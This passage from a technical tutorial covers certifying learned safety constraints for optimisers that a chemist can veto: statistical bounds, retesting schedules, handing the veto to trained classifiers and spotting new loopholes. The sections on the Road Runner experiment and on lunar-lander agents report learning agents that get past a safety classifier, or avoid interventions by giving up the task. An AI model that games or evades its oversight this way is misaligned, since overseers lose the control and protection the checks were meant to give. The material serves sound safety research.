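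The researchers got a better result by using the region as an alarm. The planner flew as before, but whenever its plan entered the region, a backup controller steered towards a flight path known to be safe. Crashes fell to 14 per cent. Until the alarm is triggered, the planner behaves as it did when they collected the labels, so the calibration still holds. A laboratory could likewise use its learned constraint to flag proposals for the chemist rather than to limit the search.

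In *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, Bao, Min and colleagues (2026) change what the margin guarantees. They want the whole accepted region to be safe at once, so that any objective can be optimised over it. For each past case, they find how far the accepted region must shrink to fit inside the true safe region, then use a high quantile of those amounts as the margin. The method needs many past cases in which the whole true region is known, but a veto reveals only one point of a single region.

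*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits how often a new policy may choose each action, relative to a policy known to be safe. If the new policy chooses no action more than five times as often as the safe one, its violation rate is at most five times as high. This suits systems that choose at random with known probabilities, but an optimiser that always returns its top candidate usually can't stay within such a limit.

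### Selected-risk calibration

*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, the paper by Thind and colleagues, keeps the simple margin and changes the test. Instead of random candidates, it uses the decisions that the optimiser returns for randomly drawn objectives. For a given target cost, meaning how much of the objective the laboratory is willing to give up for safety, the procedure is:

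1. **Candidate margins.** Take five shapes of margin, from one that is the same everywhere to one that is proportional to a second model's estimate of the local error.
2. **Equal cost.** Adjust the size of each shape until its average cost is within 1 per cent of the target.
3. **Choice.** Solve 300 new objectives with each shape and choose the shape with the fewest violations.
4. **Lock.** Make no further changes to the chosen margin.
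5. **Certification.** Solve another 300 objectives with the locked margin, count the violations, and calculate an upper bound on the selected risk. Certify the margin if the bound is no higher than the limit.

The margins are compared at an equal loss in the objective because any margin looks safer if it gives up more. Step 5 uses fresh objectives because the shape chosen in step 3 may have done well partly by chance. If five shapes all had a true risk of 12 per cent and their counts were independent, the one that did best would appear to have a risk of about 10 per cent.

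The upper bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For v violations in n trials it is the largest risk r at which v or fewer violations would still have a probability of at least ε:

U(v) = the largest r for which P(Bin(n, r) ≤ v) ≥ ε

Here Bin(n, r) is the number of violations in n independent trials, each with probability r of a violation. Thind and colleagues set a limit of 12 per cent and wanted at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly certifying any of the 40 margins in their study, so ε was 0.05/40. A margin then passes with at most 19 violations in 300 trials, an observed rate of 6.3 per cent. A laboratory testing only one margin could allow 26 violations.

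The study used the methane reactor and the Williams–Otto plant, and 28 of the 40 margins passed certification. Of these, 22 were checked on 200 further objectives each, and the highest violation rate was 5 per cent. Eight of the 12 rejected margins were also checked and had rates between 13 and 20 per cent. A second certification of all 40 on new objectives reversed one decision, for a margin with 18 violations the first time and 28 the second.

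The best margin shape depended on the problem. The procedure chose the constant margin 22 times out of 24 on the reactor, but never on the plant. In 2 of the 16 runs, no margin passed at any target cost.

A simulator gave the verdicts, 1,800 for each target cost. Of these, 1,500 went to choosing among the five shapes and 300 to certifying the one chosen. A chemist who took a minute over each verdict would need 30 hours per target cost. A laboratory that picks one margin in advance can skip the choice and needs only the certification verdicts.

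### Comparison at equal cost

In a separate test, Thind and colleagues replaced the five shapes with a correction fitted partly to the model's errors at returned decisions, and compared it with other methods. They let every method give up as much of the objective as C-MICL does at its published setting. The table gives the violation rates, and its averages include only the runs in which a comparison was possible.

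| Method | Methane reactor | Williams–Otto plant | Hanoi network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction fitted to returned decisions | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| C-MICL | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| C-MICL with the same extra data | 12% | 23% | 43% |
| Ensemble of five models | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Margin scaled to local error | 38% | 21% | 8% |
| Larger constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |
| Box around the training data | 28% | 26% | 20% |

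Across all three budgets, the fitted correction had no more violations than its rival in 57 of 62 comparisons, and significantly fewer in 53. The third row shows that extra data explains much of the gain on the reactor but little on the Hanoi network. Two rivals did slightly better than the fitted correction on that network, perhaps because its model was already very accurate.

Safety still required a large budget. At a quarter of the budget, the fitted correction had violation rates of 42, 18 and 35 per cent. Even the rates of 7 to 10 per cent in the table would usually fail the test of 19 violations in 300.

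On the reactor and the plant, keeping the search inside the convex hull of the training data cost 1.03 to 4.77 times the largest budget even at its cheapest setting, and it didn't reliably prevent violations. In one reactor run, it led to 53 violations in 200, while the fitted correction led to none and cost slightly less.

### A test with sixty proposals

A laboratory can run a much smaller version of this test. It freezes the learned constraint, the margin and the optimiser, and draws 60 objectives from the mix it expects to use. In the running example, the objectives might weight concentration differently as the price of a reagent changes. The optimiser returns one proposal for each objective, and the chemist judges all 60. A search that finds no acceptable proposal counts as a veto.

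If the true selected risk is r, the chance of no vetoes is (1 − r)^60. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9 per cent

With one veto, the bound solves (1 − r)^60 + 60r(1 − r)^59 = 0.05, and with two vetoes the equation gains another term.

| Vetoes | Upper bound from 60 proposals | Proposals needed to certify a 5% limit |
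|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 59 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 93 |
| 2 | 10.1% | 124 |

The laboratory has to choose the number of proposals in advance. Suppose it plans 60, gets one veto, and asks for 33 more, hoping to reach the second row. If the true risk is exactly 5 per cent, allowing this extension raises the chance of certifying the margin from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent. For a limit of 1 per cent, the laboratory would need 299 proposals without a veto, so a chemist's verdicts can't realistically certify very small risks.

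The 60 trials must also be independent. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), which uses the same bound to decide when software may silence hospital alarms, states this requirement. Several alarms from one patient may be genuine or false together. In a laboratory, if the 60 proposals are 12 search results and four near copies of each, they count as about 12 trials, and the bound with no vetoes is 22 per cent.

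If the optimiser has one fixed objective and always returns the same proposal, the laboratory doesn't need a bound, because it can ask the chemist about that proposal.

A laboratory may want to test several margins and keep the smallest that passes. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to do this without raising the overall chance of a false certificate. The Bonferroni correction divides the error level among the margins. With five margins, each gets 1 per cent instead of 5, and certifying a 5 per cent limit takes 90 proposals without a veto instead of 59. In fixed-sequence testing, the laboratory starts with the largest margin, moves to smaller ones, and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5 per cent, provided the laboratory chose the order before seeing the verdicts. Changing the margin changes the returned proposals, so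 the chemist has to judge a new set each time.

The ICU study avoided fixed-sequence testing because its most cautious setting silenced so few alarms that the setting could fail its test for lack of data. A laboratory can avoid this problem by asking about the same number of proposals at every margin.

### What invalidates the certificate

The certificate covers one combination of learned constraint, margin, optimiser and mix of objectives. If the laboratory refits the constraint, the boundary moves and the optimiser finds different errors. A new optimiser can also find different errors in an unchanged model, because a more thorough search is better at finding candidates that the model wrongly accepts. Thind and colleagues note that even changing the number of starting points requires a new certificate.

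If most objectives stay the same, changing the rest raises the selected risk by a limited amount. The increase is at most the total variation distance between the old and new mixes of objectives, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of objectives between the two mixes. If 10 per cent of the new objectives are of a kind the test never included, a bound of 4.9 per cent becomes 14.9 per cent.

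The selected risk can also be low on average but high for one kind of objective. If five kinds are equally common, an average of 5 per cent is compatible with 25 per cent for one kind and none for the others. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which concerns updates to deployed models, tests each of K groups separately at 1/K of the error level. Each group then needs its own sample, so certifying a 5 per cent limit for each of five kinds of objective would take 90 verdicts per kind, or 450 in total, all without a veto.

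The chemist's mistakes also affect the bound, because the test counts vetoes instead of actual violations. If the chemist catches 80 per cent of forbidden proposals, 60 approvals bound the true risk at 6.1 per cent instead of 4.9 per cent. If the chemist catches half, the bound is 9.7 per cent. If the chemist never recognises a particular danger, approvals provide no evidence about it, however many there are.

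A second chemist's labels can reveal some of these mistakes. Feldman and colleagues suggest fitting a separate unsafe region to each person's labels and checking how many of the other person's labels it covers. If the two people disagree, the laboratory can forbid everything in either region.

### How often a learning loop must retest

A loop that refits after every verdict replaces the certified constraint almost immediately, so the laboratory has to retest every version it wants to rely on without the chemist's review. It should collect verdicts for a while, refit once, freeze the result, test it, and use that version until the next test.

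Repeated testing also makes a false certificate more likely. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, study robots and other systems that learn in simulation and repeatedly receive new control policies. They point out that if every test has the same error level, these levels eventually add up to more than 1 and the overall guarantee becomes meaningless. If a laboratory tests 20 versions at a 5 per cent error level, and each version is just over the limit, the chance of at least one false certificate can reach 64 per cent.

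They instead divide a fixed lifetime error level α among the tests. In the simplest form of their schedule, the first test gets α/2, the second α/6, the third α/12, and the kth α/(k(k + 1)). However many tests there are, these levels add up to less than α. With α at 5 per cent, the number of proposals needed to certify a 5 per cent limit without a veto grows slowly:

| Version | Error level | Proposals needed |
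|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 72 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 94 |
| 3 | 0.42% | 107 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 117 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 151 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 239 |

Testing four versions would take 390 verdicts, or six and a half hours at one minute per verdict. Retesting after each of 40 vetoes would take thousands of verdicts.

Tangri and Calliess avoid some of this burden by reusing data from the policy already in operation, but their method works only with policies that choose at random with known probabilities.

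The laboratory should test each version against the same fixed limit, not against the previous version. If each version could be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could raise a risk of 5 per cent to 15 per cent. Medical statisticians use the term bio-creep for this kind of gradual decline through a series of approvals that each allow a small loss. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) found in simulations that bio-creep happened often under simple approval rules. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) suggests comparing every release with a fixed reference or keeping the total loss within a set limit.

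A laboratory can also learn from the loop's ordinary record of approvals. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) certifies margins for a robot while it is moving. It uses a running score, called an e-value, to measure the evidence against the claim that a margin is too small. In its example, the claim is that the risk of a violation is always at least 10 per cent. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.05 after each trial without a violation and by 0.55 after each violation. If the claim is true, the score has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, so the researchers can check it after every trial and stop when they like. Reaching 20 takes 62 consecutive clean trials. A test with a fixed number of trials would need only 29, but wouldn't allow early checks.

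If the system changes during the test, the score remains valid but proves less. After 62 approvals in a row from a learning loop, the laboratory could conclude that the loop's risk had been below 10 per cent at some point, but not that it still was. Trakas and colleagues therefore start new tests at regular intervals, and they use a certified margin only while a known limit on how fast the risk can change keeps the risk within bounds. In a simulated maze, the most precise version of that limit reduced the average margin to about half of one known to be safe, while the crudest version left it at 97 per cent.

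### When no margin passes

If no margin passes, the laboratory shouldn't use the one that came closest. Thind and colleagues' procedure returns nothing in this case, which leaves the user without a decision rule at that cost. Trakas and colleagues fall back on a large margin known in advance to be safe, but a laboratory learning an unstated rule rarely has one. The laboratory can instead return to the last certified version, if there is one, repeat the best mixture the chemist has already approved, or keep the chemist reviewing every proposal.

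The vetoes from the failed test are valuable training labels because they show where the optimiser exploits the model. The laboratory can refit the constraint with them, but must then test the new version on fresh objectives.

The laboratory should also check where the vetoes fall before trying a larger margin. If they all fall at v = 1 whatever the temperature, as they would in the running example, it needs verdicts at other concentrations rather than a larger margin on temperature.

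## Handing the veto to a trained model and watching for new loopholes

Once a learned constraint model has passed its tests, the laboratory may let it veto proposals without the chemist, who can't keep up with a search that makes hundreds of proposals an hour. Candidates that the model wrongly accepts then go straight to the experiment, and the optimiser keeps searching for high-scoring ones.

### The Atari experiment

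*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) is an early test of this handover in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Agents learned three Atari video games while a person watched every frame. As in the veto loop, the person judged each action before it happened. If the action was catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty.

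The researchers chose what counted as a catastrophe in each game. In Pong, it was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level, which the agent could avoid mostly by keeping away from the Coyote that chases it. The overseer could avert all of these at the last moment without being good at the game.

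For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers oversaw a slowed-down game. They then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the overseer's decisions, and set its cutoff so that it would block too much rather than too little. The Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the final version of the Blocker cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

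The Blocker had to stay on even after the agent seemed to have learned the rule. When the researchers penalised catastrophes heavily but didn't block them, the agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. After an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a forbidden action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A laboratory therefore shouldn't switch off its learned constraint just because the optimiser has stopped proposing forbidden mixtures.

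### How the agent got past the Blocker

The final Road Runner result came after an early version of the Blocker failed. An agent can score more in this game by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the harder second level. The early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker did not prevent this, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The agent's search had found a nearest unblocked strategy without representing it as evasion.

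The death rate had also spiked a few times earlier in the run, when the Blocker failed to prevent accidents. The score fell during those spikes, but after the agent found the corner, it gained points by dying.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that the Blocker failed in the corner because the corner looks different from other positions on the screen. Wrong labels probably contributed too. After the team spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, although they don't report adding any new frames. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed, because a retrained classifier also has different blind spots, and the agent may not have found the new ones.

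Twenty minutes allows only 0.06 seconds per frame, so they can't have studied every frame again. They reviewed episodes and looked for frames where the Blocker disagreed with the recorded label. A laboratory can check its vetoes the same way before it blames a failure on missing data.

The corrected Blocker was still far from perfect. At 0.0001 deaths per frame, an agent would die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

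### Simple and complex constraints

The Pong Blocker performed much better. The researchers used it to oversee agents with different designs, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and it blocked every catastrophe. Pong's rule depends on little more than the paddle's height and next move, so the Blocker could learn it from 120 examples of violations, whereas in Road Runner the Coyote can catch the agent in many different places.

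The games also differ in what the agent gains by breaking the rule. Dying in Road Runner earns points, whereas entering the forbidden zone in ordinary Pong earns nothing. In Space Invaders, an agent could benefit from shooting a slit through its barriers and firing from behind them, but the agents didn't appear to do this. The agent that had learned to seek the zone in Pong did test the Blocker, but it went on to master the ordinary game, so it presumably stopped seeking the zone. The experiments therefore can't show whether the Blocker succeeded because the rules were simple or because the agents gained nothing by breaking them.

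In the running example, the chemist's rule is as simple as the one in Pong, but breaking it raises the score, as in Road Runner. The laboratory can be more confident about handing a trained model the veto on, for example, an obsolete solvent that gives no better yield than its replacement.

### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t · ρ · N

where t is the time to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe among them, and N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see. For Pong, this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours.

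Oversight took little human time because a new agent attempts catastrophes often. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had mostly learned to avoid them, and only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. At 0.8 seconds per observation, collecting 120 catastrophic examples from this agent would take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds, or about 110 days without a break. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent can fall off ledges in many different rooms, the estimated oversight time is at least a year.

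A chemist who spends a minute on each proposal needs 4 hours to collect 120 vetoes if half the proposals are forbidden, and 200 hours if only one in a hundred is. Vetoes are therefore quickest to collect early in a campaign, when forbidden proposals are most common. But early vetoes cover only the optimiser's early mistakes, and the Road Runner agent found its loophole long after the overseer had left.

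*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) deliberately kept ρ low by sometimes starting agents next to an obstacle and by hiding the penalty for hitting it so that they wouldn't quickly learn to stay away. At 0.1 seconds per label, oversight took 3 to 5 hours per task. A laboratory can get a similar effect without danger by choosing audit labels near the learned boundary.

### Several models and a look ahead

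Xu and colleagues also replaced the single classifier with four, each with different starting weights and a different order of training data. Before every action, a learned simulator plays the agent's plan forward, and the four classifiers estimate the chance of catastrophe at each imagined step. If their average is above a cutoff of 0.96 or 0.99 at any step, a planner picks another action.

Looking ahead helps when blocking an action at the last moment would be too late to prevent a catastrophe. In two of the five tasks, a puck has to reach a target without touching a barrier. One puck can stop in a single step, while the other needs about 13 steps from full speed. A version of Saunders and colleagues' method that used the same four classifiers as the new method protected the first puck but not the second, and it also failed on the three tasks with a robot arm or a four-legged robot. The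 new method had almost no catastrophes with either puck. A single chemical run has no later steps to simulate, but looking ahead could help with a recipe that has several stages, where heating a mixture too fast in one stage causes trouble in the next.

Xu and colleagues describe the four classifiers as a way to measure uncertainty, but their blocking rule uses only the average prediction. The rule therefore can't distinguish a proposal that two classifiers confidently accept and two confidently reject from one where all four are uncertain. A laboratory could send any proposal on which the classifiers disagree to the chemist.

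Models trained on the same record can also agree and all be wrong. Suppose four models in the running example set temperature limits of 0.61, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.69, and each fits the four original verdicts. If the optimiser may propose only mixtures that all four accept, it returns u = 0.61 and v = 1, so u + v = 1.61.

### Learning from stop signals

When a person stops a long run or refuses a long recipe, the model must infer which part was at fault. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) does this without follow-up questions. An evaluator marks a whole stretch of behaviour as unsafe if any moment in it was unsafe, and every moment in the stretch gets the same label. The model then estimates the chance that a moment is safe as the share of its appearances that fall in safe stretches, and rejects it if that share is below one half.

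If the evaluator makes no mistakes, an unsafe moment never appears in a safe stretch, so with enough data the model refuses it. But the model can also refuse harmless moments that often occur near dangerous ones. For example, a harmless warming step that appears in 30 refused recipes and 10 approved ones has an estimated 25 per cent chance of being safe. The errors are therefore false rejections, which an optimiser's own proposals rarely correct.

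To save the evaluator's time, Chirra and colleagues ask only about runs that contain enough states unlike any the evaluator has already labelled. This took about 1,950 questions and worked better than asking 2,000 questions about random runs or about the runs the model was least certain about. The questions become rarer as the agent's behaviour settles, but they start again if it goes somewhere new. In Road Runner, a rule like this might have called the overseer back when the agent first ran along the top of the screen.

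In one task that limits a simulated robot's position, the agent broke the true rule on 1.9 per cent of steps. Two rival methods broke it on 11.4 and 35.2 per cent, even though they received feedback on every run. The best run of an agent that knew the rule broke it on 0.4 per cent. The learned constraint also worked for a four-legged robot. This robot broke the rule less often than one trained on the true constraint but earned a lower score, as one would expect if the learned constraint was too strict.

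A script gave all this feedback without mistakes. In some tasks, it also had to label every moment separately. In the driving tasks, for example, new agents were so dangerous that every long stretch would have been unsafe.

A model also can't learn from stop signals about a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. Feldman and colleagues tested their drone alarm, set to miss 5 per cent of failures, in a room with obstacles on both sides. When a quarter of the training flights started on one side and the rest on the other, the miss rate stayed near 5 per cent whichever side the later flights started from. When all the training flights started on one side, the miss rate rose sharply as more of the later flights started on the other. For example, suppose a new kind of failure makes up 20 per cent of the total, and the alarm misses all of it and 5 per cent of the rest. The overall miss rate is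 then 0.8 × 5 + 20, or 24 per cent.

Sometimes the model can't represent the true constraint, and more vetoes won't help. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that can detect this. When a user sees a robot heading for trouble, they give a direction, such as "left", without saying how far. Each correction rules out some constraints from a family the designers chose in advance. If the family contains a suitable constraint, the method needs no more than a known number of corrections. Otherwise, it reports that the true constraint lies outside the family. In tests with real users, including one with a robot arm pouring water, a few tens of corrections were enough.

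The running example allows a similar check. An approved audit at u = 0.8 and v = 0.1 rules out a limit on temperature alone, and also any pair of separate limits on temperature and concentration. To fit the approvals, the pair would have to allow temperatures up to 0.8 and concentrations up to 0.4, so it would accept the vetoed mixture at u = 0.7 and v = 0.4. The laboratory then needs a different family of rules.

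### Agents that learn to avoid vetoes

An agent can also learn to avoid interventions without doing its job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lunar lander that a supervisor stops if it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

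They explain this by the number of behaviours that minimise interventions. If the supervisor stops every departure from the best behaviour, only the best behaviour minimises interventions, but if it stops just one dangerous action, a huge number of behaviours do, many of them useless. Their remedy adds a second penalty, for departing from an earlier policy that already does the task fairly well. With this penalty, the lander learned to land.

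Pronovost and colleagues also tested both methods with imperfect supervisors. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded once the supervisor was gone.

| Supervisor | Avoid stops only | Avoid stops and stay near the earlier policy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 62% | 99% |
| 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps it should stop | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

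Many of the figures in the middle column are uncertain by about 20 percentage points, but the effect of a long delay is clear. The last row shows that the remedy works only if some good runs continue, because the agent can't learn from what it never reaches.

In another test, they removed the penalty for being stopped and ended the task at each stop. The agent still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed, because it lost all later reward when the task ended early. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that some learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, neither seek nor avoid interruptions.

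All the supervisors in these experiments were programs. The results also apply only partly to the veto loop, where the optimiser has a score to maximise and gains nothing from a safe but useless mixture. The danger arises if the laboratory penalises the optimiser for each veto or judges it by how few it receives.

### Signs of a new loophole

The learned constraint's own predictions can't show whether it is reliable. Feldman and colleagues tested a controller that switched to whatever actions a learned model rated least risky. The predicted risk stayed low, but the drone crashed in 50 per cent of flights, compared with 52 per cent for the original planner. The laboratory therefore needs fresh human verdicts or real outcomes to investigate a warning sign.

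Suppose the learned constraint accepts mixtures with at least a 90 per cent estimated chance of approval. The laboratory can track the share of accepted proposals whose estimates fall between 90 and 92 per cent. A rise in this share may be harmless, since the best allowed mixture often lies at the true limit. To check, the laboratory can show the chemist 20 of these proposals. If the estimates are right, the chemist should veto about two, and six or more vetoes would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. A low share doesn't prove that the constraint is safe, because the model can give a high estimate to an unfamiliar mixture that the chemist would veto.

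**A rising score with falling vetoes.** The innocent explanation is that the optimiser has learned the rule. Robotics researchers often treat a fall in interventions as progress. In *ARMADA* (2025), which combines automatic failure detection with human control, the human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points over three rounds, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier system. *ARMADA* also started with more interventions, so it had further to fall. The laboratory can check a fall of this kind by regularly giving the chemist a random sample of accepted proposals:

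| Score | Model's vetoes | Chemist's vetoes in the sample | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Falling | Few | The optimiser has learned the rule |
| Rising | Falling | Increasing | The optimiser has found a loophole |
| Falling | Falling | Few | The optimiser is avoiding vetoes at the expense of its task |
| Falling | Any | Increasing | The model is missing accidental violations |

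The last row matches the early spikes in Road Runner, and the second row matches what happened in the corner.

A cluster of accepted proposals far from any human label may be a new loophole, or it may be a good untried region. The laboratory can find such clusters by measuring the distance from each accepted proposal to the nearest one that the chemist has judged. In the example with four temperature limits, the models agree on the mixture at u = 0.61 and v = 1, but it lies 0.6 from the nearest labelled mixture, so this check would catch it. Feldman and colleagues found that an alarm based only on distance from safe flights often went off for harmless flights from new starting points.

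The laboratory should therefore hold the cluster back and ask the chemist about a random sample of it. Five approvals in a row are too few, because the violation rate could still be as high as 45 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The distance also has to reflect what makes a proposal dangerous. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports that a rival system's image-based failure predictor was unreliable when failures were visually subtle.

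If the chemist vetoes new proposals that the model accepts, the model may be wrong, but the chemist may also have made a mistake or become stricter. The laboratory can distinguish these cases by mixing in proposals that the chemist has already judged. Suppose the chemist disagrees with the model on 6 of 40 new proposals. If the chemist also reverses 5 of 40 old verdicts, inconsistency could explain most of the disagreement. If the chemist repeats all 40 old verdicts, the model is probably wrong. Reversals that all go from approval to veto suggest a stricter standard, and the laboratory should decide which standard it wants before it retrains the model.

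### When the human should return

Some reasons to bring the chemist back don't depend on a warning sign. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends human attention before an irreversible contact, in states the system hasn't trained on, when signals about the outcome disagree, and when someone proposes to change a component that affects safety. In a laboratory, these situations might be the first large batch, a solvent nobody has judged, a run that overheats although the model rated it safe, and a refit of the learned constraint.

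Saunders and colleagues suggest that in Montezuma's Revenge the overseer could rest while the agent stays in familiar rooms and return when it is about to enter a new one. If the task can wait, the overseer doesn't need to be on standby, because the system can block any action that seems to lead somewhere new and send it to a person to judge later. This suits a laboratory, where a mixture can usually wait until morning. But the rule for what counts as new must not miss a new danger, so it needs testing too.

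Random checks alone are too slow for dangerous experiments, such as those where a bad run could start a fire, though they may be tolerable when a bad run only wastes some dye. If the laboratory sends one accepted proposal in 50 to the chemist, and every proposal from a new loophole is forbidden, an average of 49 forbidden runs will go ahead before the chemist sees one.

If a check confirms a loophole, the laboratory should stop all runs from that region and have the chemist go back to reviewing every proposal, including those that look ordinary, because the optimiser may move to another loophole once the first one closes. The chemist should also recheck earlier approvals in the region, since some of them may be the wrong labels that created the loophole. A refitted model can take over again once it passes its test on fresh proposals.

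The chemist still has work to do after the handover, even when nothing goes wrong. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that people may take control less often and still spend more time on oversight, because labelling, audits and approvals take time. A laboratory that runs 500 proposals a day and checks one in 50 needs ten verdicts a day from the chemist, plus one for every proposal it holds back as unfamiliar.
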